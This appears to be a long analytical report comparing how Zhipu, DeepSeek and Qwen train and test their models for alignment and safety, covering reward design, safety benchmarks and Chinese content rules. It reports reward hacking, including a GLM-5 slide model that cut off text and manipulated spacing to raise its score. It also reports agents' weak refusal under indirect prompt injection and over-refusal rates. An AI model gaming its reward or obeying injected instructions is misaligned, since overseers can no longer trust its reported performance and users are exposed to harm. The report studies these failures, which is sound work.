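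Step-by-step training also follows a fixed sequence of steps, so the model gets no practice in exploring or recovering from its own mistakes. For more complex tasks, Zhipu lets the model make a full series of calls and see the results. The reward is 1 if every call has the correct format and the model completes the task, and 0 otherwise. The environment checks whether the task is complete, using either fixed rules or a language model as a judge.

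If the user instead asks which city will be warmer, the model can now look up the cities in either order. In Zhipu's example, the tool returns 26°C for Beijing and 29°C for Shanghai, so the answer is Shanghai. If the model first enters the wrong date, it can correct the date and try again. But one badly formatted call still reduces the reward to zero.

Longer series of calls are harder to complete. A model that gets each call right 95% of the time and can't correct mistakes completes a series of ten only about 60% of the time. A reward of 0 also doesn't show which call went wrong.

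Some of these tasks require only a series of tool calls. Others also involve talking to a user, played by another language model, who has to supply missing information. Zhipu trained separate experts on both kinds of task, then distilled those experts into the main model. It included the step-by-step training directly in General RL because its outputs were about as long as those in the other tasks and training progressed at a similar speed.

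In an evaluation on 52 programming tasks, 90.6% of GLM-4.5's tool calls succeeded, compared with 89.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 77.1% for Qwen3-Coder. The model had also learned to call tools during its agent training, so it is unclear how much Function Calling RL contributed to this result.

### Pathology RL

Some faults are serious for the user but too rare for ordinary training to correct efficiently. Zhipu's examples are mixing languages, excessive repetition and formatting mistakes, which often affect less than 1% of outputs. Zhipu penalized these faults in the other General RL tasks and also built a separate dataset of prompts that were especially likely to cause them.

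Suppose the model mixes Chinese and English in 0.5% of its answers. The fault could occur in 20% of the answers to 2.5% of prompts and never in answers to the others (0.2 × 0.025 = 0.005). The training program draws 1,000 prompts and generates eight answers to each. GRPO learns from the penalty for mixing languages only if the eight answers to a prompt include both faulty and clean ones.

| | 1,000 random prompts | 1,000 selected prompts |
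|---|---|---|
| Prompts that can cause the fault | 25 | 1,000 |
| Expected faulty answers out of 8,000 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Groups with faulty and clean answers | About 21 | About 830 |

The selected prompts provide 40 times as many useful groups as random prompts. To obtain 830 useful groups, the program would have to generate about 320,000 answers to random prompts, instead of 8,000 to the selected ones.

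Finding the prompts also takes computation. If Zhipu had to test 40,000 random prompts eight times each to find the 1,000 that cause trouble, the search alone would use 320,000 answers. The method would then reduce the total number of answers generated only if the team reused the prompts over many training steps or for later models. User complaints could make the search much smaller. Zhipu doesn't explain how it found its prompts.

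The training could also overcorrect. A Chinese answer about programming may need English function names, and a penalty on every English word would make the answer worse. Zhipu says that Pathology RL reduced the remaining errors, but it doesn't report error rates from before and after, or results on prompts where mixing languages is appropriate.

### General RL in GLM-5

The February 2026 report remains the main account of this training for later models. In its *GLM-5* repository, Zhipu asks people who use any model in the series to cite that report. General RL now comes just before the final distillation.

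For GLM-4.5, Zhipu had divided the stage by type of training. *GLM-5* instead sets out three aims for the answers:

- *Foundational correctness* means avoiding factual errors, faulty logic, ignored instructions and awkward language.
- *Emotional intelligence* means being empathetic and insightful, in a style close to natural human conversation.
- *Task-specific quality* means doing particular jobs well, such as writing, translation, role play and answering questions.

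Zhipu treats correctness as a prerequisite for the other two aims, because a polished answer can still mislead. The team could easily enforce this by giving incorrect answers no reward. If it instead adds the scores together, a warm tone could make up for a factual error. The report doesn't specify which method the team used. The stated aims also don't include safety, which was one of the criteria for GLM-4.5's annotators.

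The rewards come from rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models. An outcome reward model scores an answer, as ChatGLM's reward model did. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an evaluation or a score, much like CritiqueLLM. Zhipu is more explicit than before about the weaknesses of both kinds of model. Outcome reward models give steadier scores and make training more efficient, but a policy can exploit superficial patterns that raise the score. Generative reward models are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more.

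Suppose answer A deserves a 7 and answer B a 6. If a generative reward model's scores are right on average but have a standard deviation of 1, it ranks B higher about 24% of the time. Averaging four scores for each answer reduces this to about 8%. If an outcome reward model instead always adds 1.5 points for headings, and only B has them, it ranks B higher every time, and averaging doesn't help. Over many training steps, random errors tend to cancel out, while a consistent preference for headings changes how the model being trained writes.

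Models can also exploit rules. In a separate part of the work on GLM-5, Zhipu trained a model to make presentation slides, rewarding measurable properties of the page such as the size and position of each element. The model learned to cut off text that was too long and to manipulate the spacing, so the team closed these loopholes by changing the program that displayed and measured the slides. The share of pages with the correct proportions rose from 40% to 92%, and in a human evaluation GLM-5's slides had an overall win rate of 67.5% against GLM-4.5's.

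The most distinctive change is the use of answers written by human experts. Zhipu had observed that models trained only on model-generated answers tend to develop a recognizable style, often wordy and formulaic, so it added the experts' answers as examples of style and quality.

This partly reverses the original approach of RLHF, which saved effort by having people judge answers instead of writing them. Annotators who only choose between two formulaic answers can't show the model a better one, so having people write answers may be worth the extra effort when the goal is to improve style.

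It is less clear how Zhipu used the experts' answers in training. It could have trained the policy to imitate them directly, as it did with the human-written examples in ChatGLM's PPO stage, or given them to the judges for comparison. Direct imitation would teach particular wording, while a judge could reward answers that are equally natural but quite different. The report also doesn't specify how many answers the experts wrote, or whether Zhipu still trained the outcome reward models on human preference pairs.

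Zhipu compared GLM-5 with GLM-4.7 on translation, multilingual dialogue, instruction following, world knowledge and tool calling, and found improvements in all five. Two of the internal tests consist of user-reported failures, one with 450 cases of ignored instructions and the other with 200 cases of faulty tool calls. These tests measure problems that matter in practice, but they may exaggerate progress if the failures came mostly from older GLM models. AlignBench's difficulty filter put ChatGLM at a disadvantage for the same reason.

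None of the five areas measures emotional intelligence directly, though multilingual dialogue comes closest. The evidence there comes from ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote between anonymous models, and from human scores on 141 conversations. People may like an answer for many reasons, so a higher rating or score could come from greater empathy, better knowledge or a more agreeable tone.

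## Safety in training and testing

Of Zhipu's technical reports, the one on GLM-4 most fully describes what the company does for safety beyond asking annotators to consider it.

### Data removal and the red team

Zeng and colleagues describe safety measures at several points in training. Before pre-training, the team removed blacklisted web pages and text containing sensitive keywords. It later checked each example in the alignment data and dropped any that seemed risky. Zhipu also has a red team that tries to provoke unsafe answers with tricky questions. The company collects the questions and GLM-4's harmful answers, has annotators improve these pairs, and uses the results for further training.

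A keyword filter takes little enough computation to run on trillions of tokens, but it ignores context. If the list included the names of poisons, the filter would remove first-aid advice along with instructions for making poison. A model needs some of that information to be safe, since it can't warn a user against mixing two cleaning products if its training data never covered the danger. Zhipu hasn't published the keywords or the blacklist, so it is unclear how much useful text the filter removed, or whether the "sensitive" words were mainly violent, sexual or political.

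Dropping risky alignment examples could also backfire if it removes dangerous requests paired with good refusals. The red team's corrected answers help replace those examples. Suppose a user admitted stealing a phone and GLM-4 explained how to unlock it. An annotator could replace the explanation with a refusal, and training on the new answer would make the model more likely to refuse next time. It might still comply if the user reworded the request or spread it over several messages. Zeng and colleagues don't report the size of the red team, the number of corrected answers, or how often GLM-4 gave harmful answers before and after this training.

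*GLM-4.5* has much less on safety in training. Its account of the pre-training data covers quality measures, such as removing near-identical pages generated from templates, but doesn't mention sensitive keywords, a blacklist or a red team. *GLM-5* has no section on safety and no safety score. It reports results on CyberGym, which tests AI agents on real software vulnerabilities. GLM-5 scored 43.2, up from 23.5 for GLM-4.7, and the team presents this as progress in coding without discussing misuse. Six months later, Zhipu acknowledged in the model card for GLM-5.3 that hacking ability was growing faster than the company had expected. Zhipu may well have kept its filters and red team without writing about them again.

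### How SafetyBench works

Zhipu's published safety scores for GLM-4 and GLM-4.5 come from SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2023) chose this format for the benchmark because a program can mark the answers. Free text would have needed human judges, who are slow and expensive, or automatic classifiers, few of which were accurate across many kinds of risk.

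The questions cover offensiveness, unfairness and bias, physical health, mental health, illegal activities, ethics and morality, and privacy and property. In one, the model has to identify which of several actions are safe ways to stop food from drying out in the microwave. The actions include heating the food in the oven and covering it with a damp paper towel, and the model picks from four combinations, such as "1, 2, 4".

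About 2,000 questions came from exams and other online sources, including Chinese middle-school papers on health and law. ChatGPT drafted another 3,500 or so, which people checked, and the rest came from existing datasets. The team translated the questions with Baidu's software rather than ChatGPT, which sometimes refused to translate them or changed an unsafe option into a safe one.

The researchers started from a list of eight kinds of risk but left out "sensitive topics", because the accepted answers to political questions might differ between Chinese and English. AlignBench also excludes sensitive questions, so neither benchmark shows how Zhipu's models handle politics.

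Most of the SafetyBench team worked at Tsinghua, some in the Knowledge Engineering Group, which Zhipu grew out of. Four of the ten authors' names also appear on the GLM-4 report. One is Minlie Huang, SafetyBench's corresponding author and later an adviser on GLM-5. So Zhipu was again reporting results on a test its own collaborators had written. But scoring against fixed answers leaves less room for favouritism than using a judge model, and GPT-4 came first in the original ranking.

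### Zhipu's scores

The table combines results from the SafetyBench paper and Zhipu's two reports. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Category | ChatGLM2 (2023) | GPT-4 (0613) | GLM-4 (0520) | GLM-4.5 | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and morality | 88.7 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 94.3 | 92.0 | 87.0 |
| Illegal activities | 92.3 | 93.3 | 91.3 | 91.0 | 94.3 | 81.7 |
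| Mental health | 94.3 | 93.0 | 93.3 | 94.7 | 95.3 | 86.7 |
| Offensiveness | 83.7 | 87.7 | 86.3 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 77.7 |
| Physical health | 92.3 | 96.7 | 92.3 | 96.7 | 95.7 | 92.0 |
| Privacy and property | 89.7 | 91.3 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 85.7 |
| Unfairness and bias | 66.3 | 73.3 | 66.0 | 77.4 | 74.0 | 73.7 |
| **Overall** | **86.8** | **89.7** | **87.2** | **89.9** | **89.7** | **83.5** |

The ChatGLM2, GPT-4 and GLM-4 scores come from a Chinese subset of the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues created it because Chinese companies' online services blocked many of the original questions. They removed questions with highly sensitive keywords, then chose 300 from each category, 2,100 in all. iFlytek's Spark still has no scores for bias or illegal activities because its filter blocked questions in those categories. The subset makes it easier to compare models behind different filters, but it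 leaves out questions on which the companies' policies are most likely to differ.

GLM-4 scored 2.5 points below GPT-4, a difference of about 50 questions. It trailed each of the three GPT-4 models most on bias. Zeng and colleagues write that it trailed the GPT-4 family especially on physical health, but it scored slightly higher there than both versions of GPT-4 Turbo they tested (92.3 to 92.0).

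The GPT-4 scores in Zhipu's report match those in the SafetyBench paper in every category, so Zhipu probably reused the 2023 results. ChatGLM2 scored 86.8 in that paper. If Zhipu tested GLM-4 in the same way, the score rose by 0.4 points, or about nine questions, over two generations of development. SafetyBench doesn't include the kind of tricky question the red team asks, so the score may not reflect what the red team achieved.

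GLM-4.5's lead over GPT-4.1 amounts to three or four questions in 2,100, so the two are effectively level. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored 90.5. DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored well below these models, and below DeepSeek's V3 model, which scored 88.8. The GLM-4.5 team doesn't explain why.

The rise from 87.2 for GLM-4 to 89.9 for GLM-4.5 may not reflect progress, because the test conditions may have changed. The GLM-4.5 report describes the full bilingual benchmark and doesn't specify which questions the team used. The team probably used the Chinese subset again. That subset has 300 questions per category, each worth a third of a point, so scores on it should end in .0, .3 or .7, and 48 of the 49 category scores in the report do. Zhang and colleagues showed the models five solved examples before each question on this subset, but neither Zhipu report specifies whether its team did the same.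 GLM-4.5 can also reason at length before it answers, and its report doesn't specify whether it did so in this test.

GLM-4.5's weakest category was bias, where it scored 77.4, and Zhipu says it is still working on this. That score was nevertheless the second best of the seven models compared. GLM-4.5 ranked lower on offensiveness, where only DeepSeek-R1 scored below it and Kimi K2, the leader, scored more than seven points higher.

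A model can score low on bias without being prejudiced. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes missed the meaning of a slang term or a reference to a regional stereotype. It also mistook neutral descriptions of discrimination for expressions of it. But random guessing gets about half of the bias questions right, compared with about a quarter of those on illegal activities, so a score of 77.4 on bias is less impressive than it looks.

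### Knowing the safe answer and giving it

A model that can pick the safe option won't necessarily give safe answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this by rewriting 70 difficult Chinese questions as ordinary requests. The microwave question, for example, became a request for advice on keeping food moist, with the original list of actions in one version and without it in another. People then judged whether six models' answers were safe.

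| Model | Safe answers, without list | Safe answers, with list | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.4% | 75.7% | 78.6% |
| Baichuan2 (13B) | 88.6% | 64.3% | 60.0% |
| Qwen (7B) | 81.4% | 60.0% | 54.3% |
| InternLM (7B) | 78.6% | 54.3% | 50.0% |
| Chinese Llama 2 (13B) | 78.6% | 48.6% | 44.3% |
| Baichuan (13B) | 75.7% | 38.6% | 22.9% |

Models that chose better on SafetyBench also tended to write safer answers, with correlations of 0.99 when the request included the list and 0.91 when it didn't. This is reasonable evidence that SafetyBench measures something relevant to ordinary advice. But results on the two tasks can still differ widely. The weakest model got more than three-quarters of the choices wrong, yet gave safe answers to three-quarters of the open requests.

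A more worrying failure is the opposite one, in which a model knows that breaking into a stolen phone is illegal but still explains how to do it. The experiment provides little evidence about this because it used SafetyBench's own questions, which include no adversarial prompts. Zhang and colleagues consider this an ethical advantage, since attackers can't reuse the questions. But a single multiple-choice question can't show whether a model would give in to a user who disguises a harmful request or keeps pressing after a refusal.

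A high refusal rate doesn't guarantee adversarial robustness. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for models used in education, compares models developed in China and the United States. The Chinese models scored 94.7% to 99.7% on its refusal tasks, and the American ones scored 39.5% to 50.4%. On adversarial robustness, however, several of the Chinese models scored between 40% and 70%, while GPT-5.4 scored 100% and Claude scored 90.2%.

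### Tests by outsiders

Outside tests are less favorable to some of Zhipu's smaller models. *SafetyFlow* (2025) describes a system of AI agents that builds safety benchmarks automatically. Its results include four GLM models from April 2025, a few months before GLM-4.5.

| Model | Safety rate | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Mini | 94.8% | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.3% | 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.9% | 12 |
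| GLM-4-32B | 69.7% | 16 |
| GLM-4-9B | 69.5% | 17 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 62.1% | 19 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 61.9% | 20 |

Size doesn't explain the low scores, because the 9B and 32B versions scored equally well and the much smaller Phi-4-Mini came second. The GLM-Z1 models, which Zhipu trained for reasoning, had safety rates seven to eight points below those of the corresponding GLM-4 models. Reinforcement learning for correct solutions may have made the GLM-Z1 models less likely to refuse requests, much as RLHF had made ChatGLM worse at producing JSON, but the scores alone can't establish the cause.

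These results are hard to reconcile with SafetyBench, on which GLM-4 had come within a few points of GPT-4 a year earlier. The models are different, so GLM-4.5 may have been much safer than smaller related models. But the contrast would also make sense if Zhipu's models are better at recognizing safe behaviour than at behaving safely.

A newer test, of GLM-5.2, is more favourable. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a competing family of open models, compares four models on the same 311 agent tasks, run with the same software. The table leaves out 20 multi-round tasks, which the report warns against using to rank the models.

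| Result | Tasks | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | K2-Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully refused a direct malicious request | 194 | 71.6% | 69.6% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Gave no actionable help with a direct malicious request | 194 | 77.3% | 74.7% | 65.5% | 66.0% |
| Fully refused under indirect prompt injection | 40 | 22.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| Refused when it should have helped | 57 | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

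GLM-5.2's first place is more credible because the K2-Horizon team had no obvious reason to favor a competitor. On direct requests, it leads Kimi K3 by only four tasks but DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 25, and the larger gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It wrongly refused only one harmless task, so it didn't come first by refusing everything.

Although GLM-5.2 ranked first, it still gave actionable help with about 44 of the 194 malicious requests. It did worse on indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides harmful instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. It fully refused in only 9 of the 40 tasks that tested this. That is a small sample, and an agent that doesn't fully refuse may still do little harm. But the weakness matters because Zhipu now promotes its models for long coding and agent tasks, in which they read a lot of text that the user hasn't checked.

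### Chinese content rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and take steps to prevent discrimination. The measures ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, damages the country's image or promotes separatism. They also ban false and harmful information and the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem (for example by retraining the model) and report it to the authorities.

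In February 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee added more detailed requirements. Providers should filter illegal content out of their training data using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks. Their models should refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions that they ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of another set that they ought to answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system and history, so a chatbot that avoids these subjects would fail.

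These rules overlap with Zhipu's instruction to its ChatGLM annotators to mark down content that could provoke controversy. An answer that criticizes Communist Party rule might count against a model under both. But the rules don't ban controversy, and many lawful subjects are controversial, including how strictly parents should raise their children. Zhipu's papers don't attribute the criterion to the rules, and a company might want its chatbot to avoid arguments for purely commercial reasons. GLM-4's keyword filter also resembles the 2024 requirement, but GLM-4 was already available when the committee issued it.

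Tests of political content could show how these policies affect Zhipu's models. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) examines whether state control of information carries over into the refusals of ten models, including Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, but none from Zhipu. The researchers submitted each prompt both as written and with an attack meant to bypass refusals, and they counted a block by the platform's content filter as a refusal. That reflects what users of an online service experience, but someone who downloads GLM's weights and runs them privately avoids Zhipu's online filters, so a test of GLM would need to cover both the online service and the downloaded weights.

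## What alignment means in practice at Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen

Zhipu, its Chinese competitor DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team all describe alignment as bringing a model's answers closer to human preferences. This definition doesn't specify, among other things, whose preferences count or what should happen when a useful answer might also be dangerous. Each company settles these questions when it instructs annotators, designs rewards and picks tests.

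DeepSeek's most detailed account is *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). R1 is a reasoning model that shares its base model with the chat model in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers a preview of a newer series. The Qwen team listed its labelling criteria in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and outlined a later set of rewards in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

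| | Zhipu | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| What annotators or judges prefer | People choose the better answer overall, considering helpfulness and safety (ChatGLM) or dimensions such as instruction following, safety and factual correctness (GLM-4.5) | DeepSeek-V3 chooses the more helpful, relevant and concise answer (R1); the model in training judges answers with the help of rubrics (V4) | People and automated judges look for truthful, helpful, concise, relevant, harmless and unbiased answers (Qwen2.5) |
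| How safety enters the reward | As part of one overall preference | Through a separate reward model, on safety prompts only (R1); no separate safety reward mentioned (V4) | As part of the criteria for one reward model (Qwen2.5) |
| What corrects for length and style | Length-balanced pairs (ChatGLM); penalties for faults such as mixed languages (GLM-4.5); answers by human experts (GLM-5) | Preferred and rejected answers of similar length, a language reward and a short run (R1); length penalties for each reasoning mode (V4) | A labelling criterion for conciseness (Qwen2.5) |
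| Tests of alignment or user preference | AlignBench and human comparisons (ChatGLM); human scores (GLM-4.5) | AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard (R1); comparisons of Chinese writing and office work (V4) | AlignBench |

The Qwen column may be out of date, because Alibaba announced Qwen3.5 in February 2026 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in April. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), a paper on reward design, cites only blog posts for the two models.

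### What makes one answer better than another

Zhipu and Qwen gave their annotators similar advice. Both wanted accurate, useful and harmless answers that do what the user asked. Qwen also wanted conciseness and "debiasing", which means avoiding bias about gender, race, nationality or politics and treating all topics fairly. ChatGLM's annotators had to consider whether an answer could provoke controversy, so they could mark down an even-handed answer that meets Qwen's debiasing criterion. Both companies must follow the same Chinese content rules, so their treatment of political questions probably differs less than their wording does.

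The published criteria don't rank these qualities. Qwen's definition of harmlessness requires the model to prioritize user safety, which suggests that safety should take priority when it conflicts with helpfulness, but the list doesn't specify how much helpfulness an annotator should give up for it. OpenAI told labellers doing the final evaluations in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, that for most tasks, being truthful and harmless matters more than being helpful. Zhipu could have given its annotators a similar rule and still collected a single preference.

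For R1, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 instead of people to compare pairs of answers, with the judging instructions from the Arena-Hard benchmark. The model first writes its own answer to the prompt, then checks the two candidates for mistakes. It also assesses whether each one is helpful, relevant and concise, whether it is creative where the task calls for that, and whether it leaves out anything important, but safety is not one of the criteria.

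The instructions also tell the judge to treat asking for clarification as more helpful than guessing when a request is ambiguous. ChatGLM's prompt filter removed ambiguous requests, so Zhipu's annotators rarely had the chance to reward a good clarifying question. If DeepSeek's prompts included enough vague requests, R1's reward model could learn to score good clarifying questions highly.

V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept the pair only if the average difference was greater than 1. If the five possible verdicts are scored 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better", a pair with verdicts of 2, 1, 1 and 1 is kept because they average 1.25, while a pair with four verdicts of 1 is dropped. Zhipu removed ties but kept narrow preferences, giving them the same label as obvious ones. DeepSeek's labels should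 contain less noise, but its reward model is trained on few pairs of similar quality, which are the pairs it has to judge once the policy becomes good.

This process produced 66,000 pairs, compared with the 221,866 human comparisons behind ChatGLM. Guo and colleagues still describe their reward models as capturing human preferences, but the models do so only indirectly, to the extent that V3's judgements resemble people's. The prompts came from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data, but those users didn't choose between the answers. Qwen2.5's team used both human and automated labelling, but *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* doesn't give the proportions.

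With V4, DeepSeek stopped using reward models that output only a score. The model in training now also acts as the judge, guided by rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. *DeepSeek-V4* credits this method with robust scoring and better performance from a small but diverse set of human annotations, but offers no comparison with a conventional reward model. One risk is that a model which has learned the wrong year for the Beijing Olympics could write that year in its answer and then, as the judge, accept it. For GLM-5, Zhipu kept reward models that output a score and used generative judges alongside them. For Qwen3, Alibaba trained a reward model on human preference data and added a separate judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scores answers against a reference.

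All three developers now use preferences mainly for requests that have no checkable answer, such as essays and advice. DeepSeek trained R1 on about 80,000 reasoning prompts in mathematics, programming, science and logic. A program can check the answers, and the reward for correctness is 1 or 0 in most cases. Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models on these tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in long training runs. The Qwen2.5 team used DPO for similar tasks. It sampled answers from the SFT model, checked them by running code or matching known solutions, and built about 150,000 pairs of passing and failing answers. Zhipu also used checkable rewards to train GLM-4.5's reasoning.

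### Where safety enters the reward

R1 is the clearest exception to the use of a single overall preference. Alongside a helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled individually as safe or unsafe, rather than compared in pairs. The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, to avoid interfering with how R1 reasons. The safety model also scores the reasoning, because harmful instructions can appear there even if the final answer leaves them out.

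DeepSeek assigns each of R1's general prompts to either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and the answers get only the matching reward. The reward never adds the two scores or weighs one against the other, so it doesn't make the trade-off between the two aims explicit. The reinforcement-learning data had 66,000 helpfulness questions and 12,000 safety questions, so about 15% of the general prompts used the safety reward if DeepSeek sampled them evenly.

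A model can respond to a request for help with a locked phone by explaining how to bypass the lock, refusing, or describing how to recover the phone through the manufacturer with proof of purchase.

- If the prompt is in the safety set, the refusal and the recovery advice are both safe. The safety model has no reason to prefer the useful one.
- If the prompt is in the helpfulness set, the instructions for bypassing the lock may well score highest, and no safety score counts against them.
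- Under Zhipu's single preference, an annotator can choose the recovery advice over both of the others.

DeepSeek therefore makes the trade-off when it sorts the prompts, before training starts. That decision is easier to inspect and change than thousands of individual annotator choices. But for a borderline request, the single label can reward an answer that is both safe and useful, which neither of R1's rewards is designed to do.

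Guo and colleagues tested the result on 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, covering discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics. GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or a rejection, meaning an unhelpful refusal or a block by a filter. On a sample, its labels matched human judgments more than 95% of the time.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% |
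| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% |

Without its filter, R1 gave the most unsafe answers of any model in the table, despite its dedicated safety reward. Qwen2.5, which uses a single reward model for safety and everything else, rejected questions about equally often but gave unsafe answers to roughly 128 fewer. The difference may not come from the reward designs, because R1 reasons at length and Qwen2.5 doesn't, and the results for other companies' models may include the effects of those companies' own filters. Still, the results count against the assumption that a separate safety reward produces a safer model.

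The comparison with V3 is closer, since both DeepSeek models come from the same base. R1 did about as well as V3 on discrimination, but gave more unsafe answers on illegal activities (28.9%, against 17.3% for V3) and harmful behaviour (32.5%, against 17.5%). Zhipu's SafetyBench results for later versions of the two models are consistent with this. One plausible explanation is that long training on reasoning made R1 better at working out practical plans, including harmful ones. The DeepSeek team itself warns that stronger reasoning can make dangerous instructions more feasible.

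Including the reasoning in the safety reward didn't make the reasoning safe either. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, R1 without its filter scored 58.0% for safety when testers judged only the final answers and 35.0% when they included the reasoning. Many of the failures concerned copyright, such as requests for song lyrics, so the scores exaggerate the physical danger. The 23-point gap still shows that the reasoning often contained material that the final answer left out.

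DeepSeek gets much of its measured safety from a filter. If the user's message contains a keyword on the filter's list, V3 reviews the conversation against eleven standards, which range from compliance with local laws to avoiding false medical advice. The system can then retract the answer. With the filter on, R1's unsafe answers fell by two-thirds, but its rejections rose almost fivefold. People who download the weights and run R1 themselves do not get the filter, and the team recommends that they build a similar one.

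*DeepSeek-V4* doesn't mention a separate safety reward. The team trained more than ten expert models, in subjects such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, and distilled them into one. One of the unnamed experts could cover safety, or the rubrics could include it. The report's table of contents has no section on safety, so R1's design may not describe what DeepSeek does now.

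### Length and style

The three companies correct for length at different stages. Zhipu balanced ChatGLM's training pairs by length, while Qwen told its annotators to value brevity. Suppose two Beijing itineraries contain the same information, but one is 250 tokens long and the other 400. Balancing is meant to keep length from affecting the reward model's scores, so the two should score the same. Under Qwen's criteria, annotators should prefer the shorter one, and the reward model should learn to penalize padding.

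Qwen's approach is better in principle, because users don't want padding, but it relies on annotators to resist the common preference for long answers. The description of the reward model in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* doesn't include how often annotators chose the shorter answer. The stated aims had changed by Qwen3. *Qwen3 Technical Report* defines preference alignment on open-ended requests as improving helpfulness, engagement and style. That definition omits conciseness, and a more engaging answer can easily be longer.

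DeepSeek instructed R1's judge to prefer concise answers and kept the preferred and rejected answers comparable in length across the whole dataset. If only the average lengths match, this control is weaker than Zhipu's. Suppose the preferred answer is 30 tokens longer in 700 pairs and 70 tokens shorter in 300. Both differences total 21,000 tokens, so the averages are identical, but always choosing the longer answer is still right 70% of the time. Zhipu's buckets would separate the 30-token gaps from the 70-token ones and balance each group.

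DeepSeek's other safeguard was to keep training on preference rewards short. The final stage of R1's reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and the preference rewards applied only to the last 400. Guo and colleagues had found that with more steps, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming, which they call reward hacking. Hou and colleagues didn't publish a comparable curve for ChatGLM, whose reward model was also weak on code.

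DeepSeek also gave R1 a reward equal to the share of words in its reasoning that were in the target language. If the user wrote in Chinese and 180 of the 200 words of reasoning were in Chinese, the reward was 0.9. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this kept the reasoning in one language. Mathematics results barely changed, but coding got slightly worse, perhaps because programming terms are often English. DeepSeek kept the reward despite this, saying that people prefer readable reasoning.

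V4's length penalties instead control how long the model reasons in each of its modes, with a weaker penalty in the mode for the hardest problems, so they don't necessarily discourage a padded final answer. DeepSeek also found a source of length bias unrelated to preferences. Its computing cluster can interrupt a model partway through an answer. If the software discarded the unfinished text and started again, short answers would survive more often than long ones. With a 10% chance of interruption for every 1,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer finishes without interruption 90% of the time and a 10,000-token answer only 35%. Training on the surviving answers would push the model towards short answers, so DeepSeek saves each token and resumes where the model stopped.

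### The tests that count as alignment

In the last stage of training, R1's scores improved more on preference tests than on any others. The next table compares R1-Zero, which learned only from checkable rewards on reasoning tasks, with R1 just before the last stage and the finished model.

| Test | R1-Zero | Before the last stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
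| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preference, adjusted for length) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (preference) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

R1-Zero was already excellent at mathematics but bad at producing answers that a judge would prefer. In this table, nearly all the gains from later training are in preference and instruction following, which is roughly what DeepSeek wanted from that training.

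The two preference scores are hard to trust fully, however. GPT-4 Turbo judged both tests, and DeepSeek had labelled its reward data with Arena-Hard's own judging instructions. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 to produce answers that one language model rated highly under those instructions, and then another language model judged R1's test answers. Some of the 17-point gain on Arena-Hard may come from fitting R1's answers to such judges. Zhipu also helped develop its own test, AlignBench, but there is no evidence that it trained ChatGLM's reward model on AlignBench verdicts.

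Human votes suggest that R1's improvement wasn't only an artefact. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena with OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini model, in a ranking that adjusts for style, including length and formatting. The ranking covers only the finished model, so it can't show how much the last stage contributed.

AlignBench is a common test for the three companies, but it is less useful for comparing their newest models. The standard benchmarks in *DeepSeek-V4* cover knowledge, reasoning, long documents and agent tasks. They don't include AlignBench, AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard, and the main comparison for GLM-5 also omits AlignBench.

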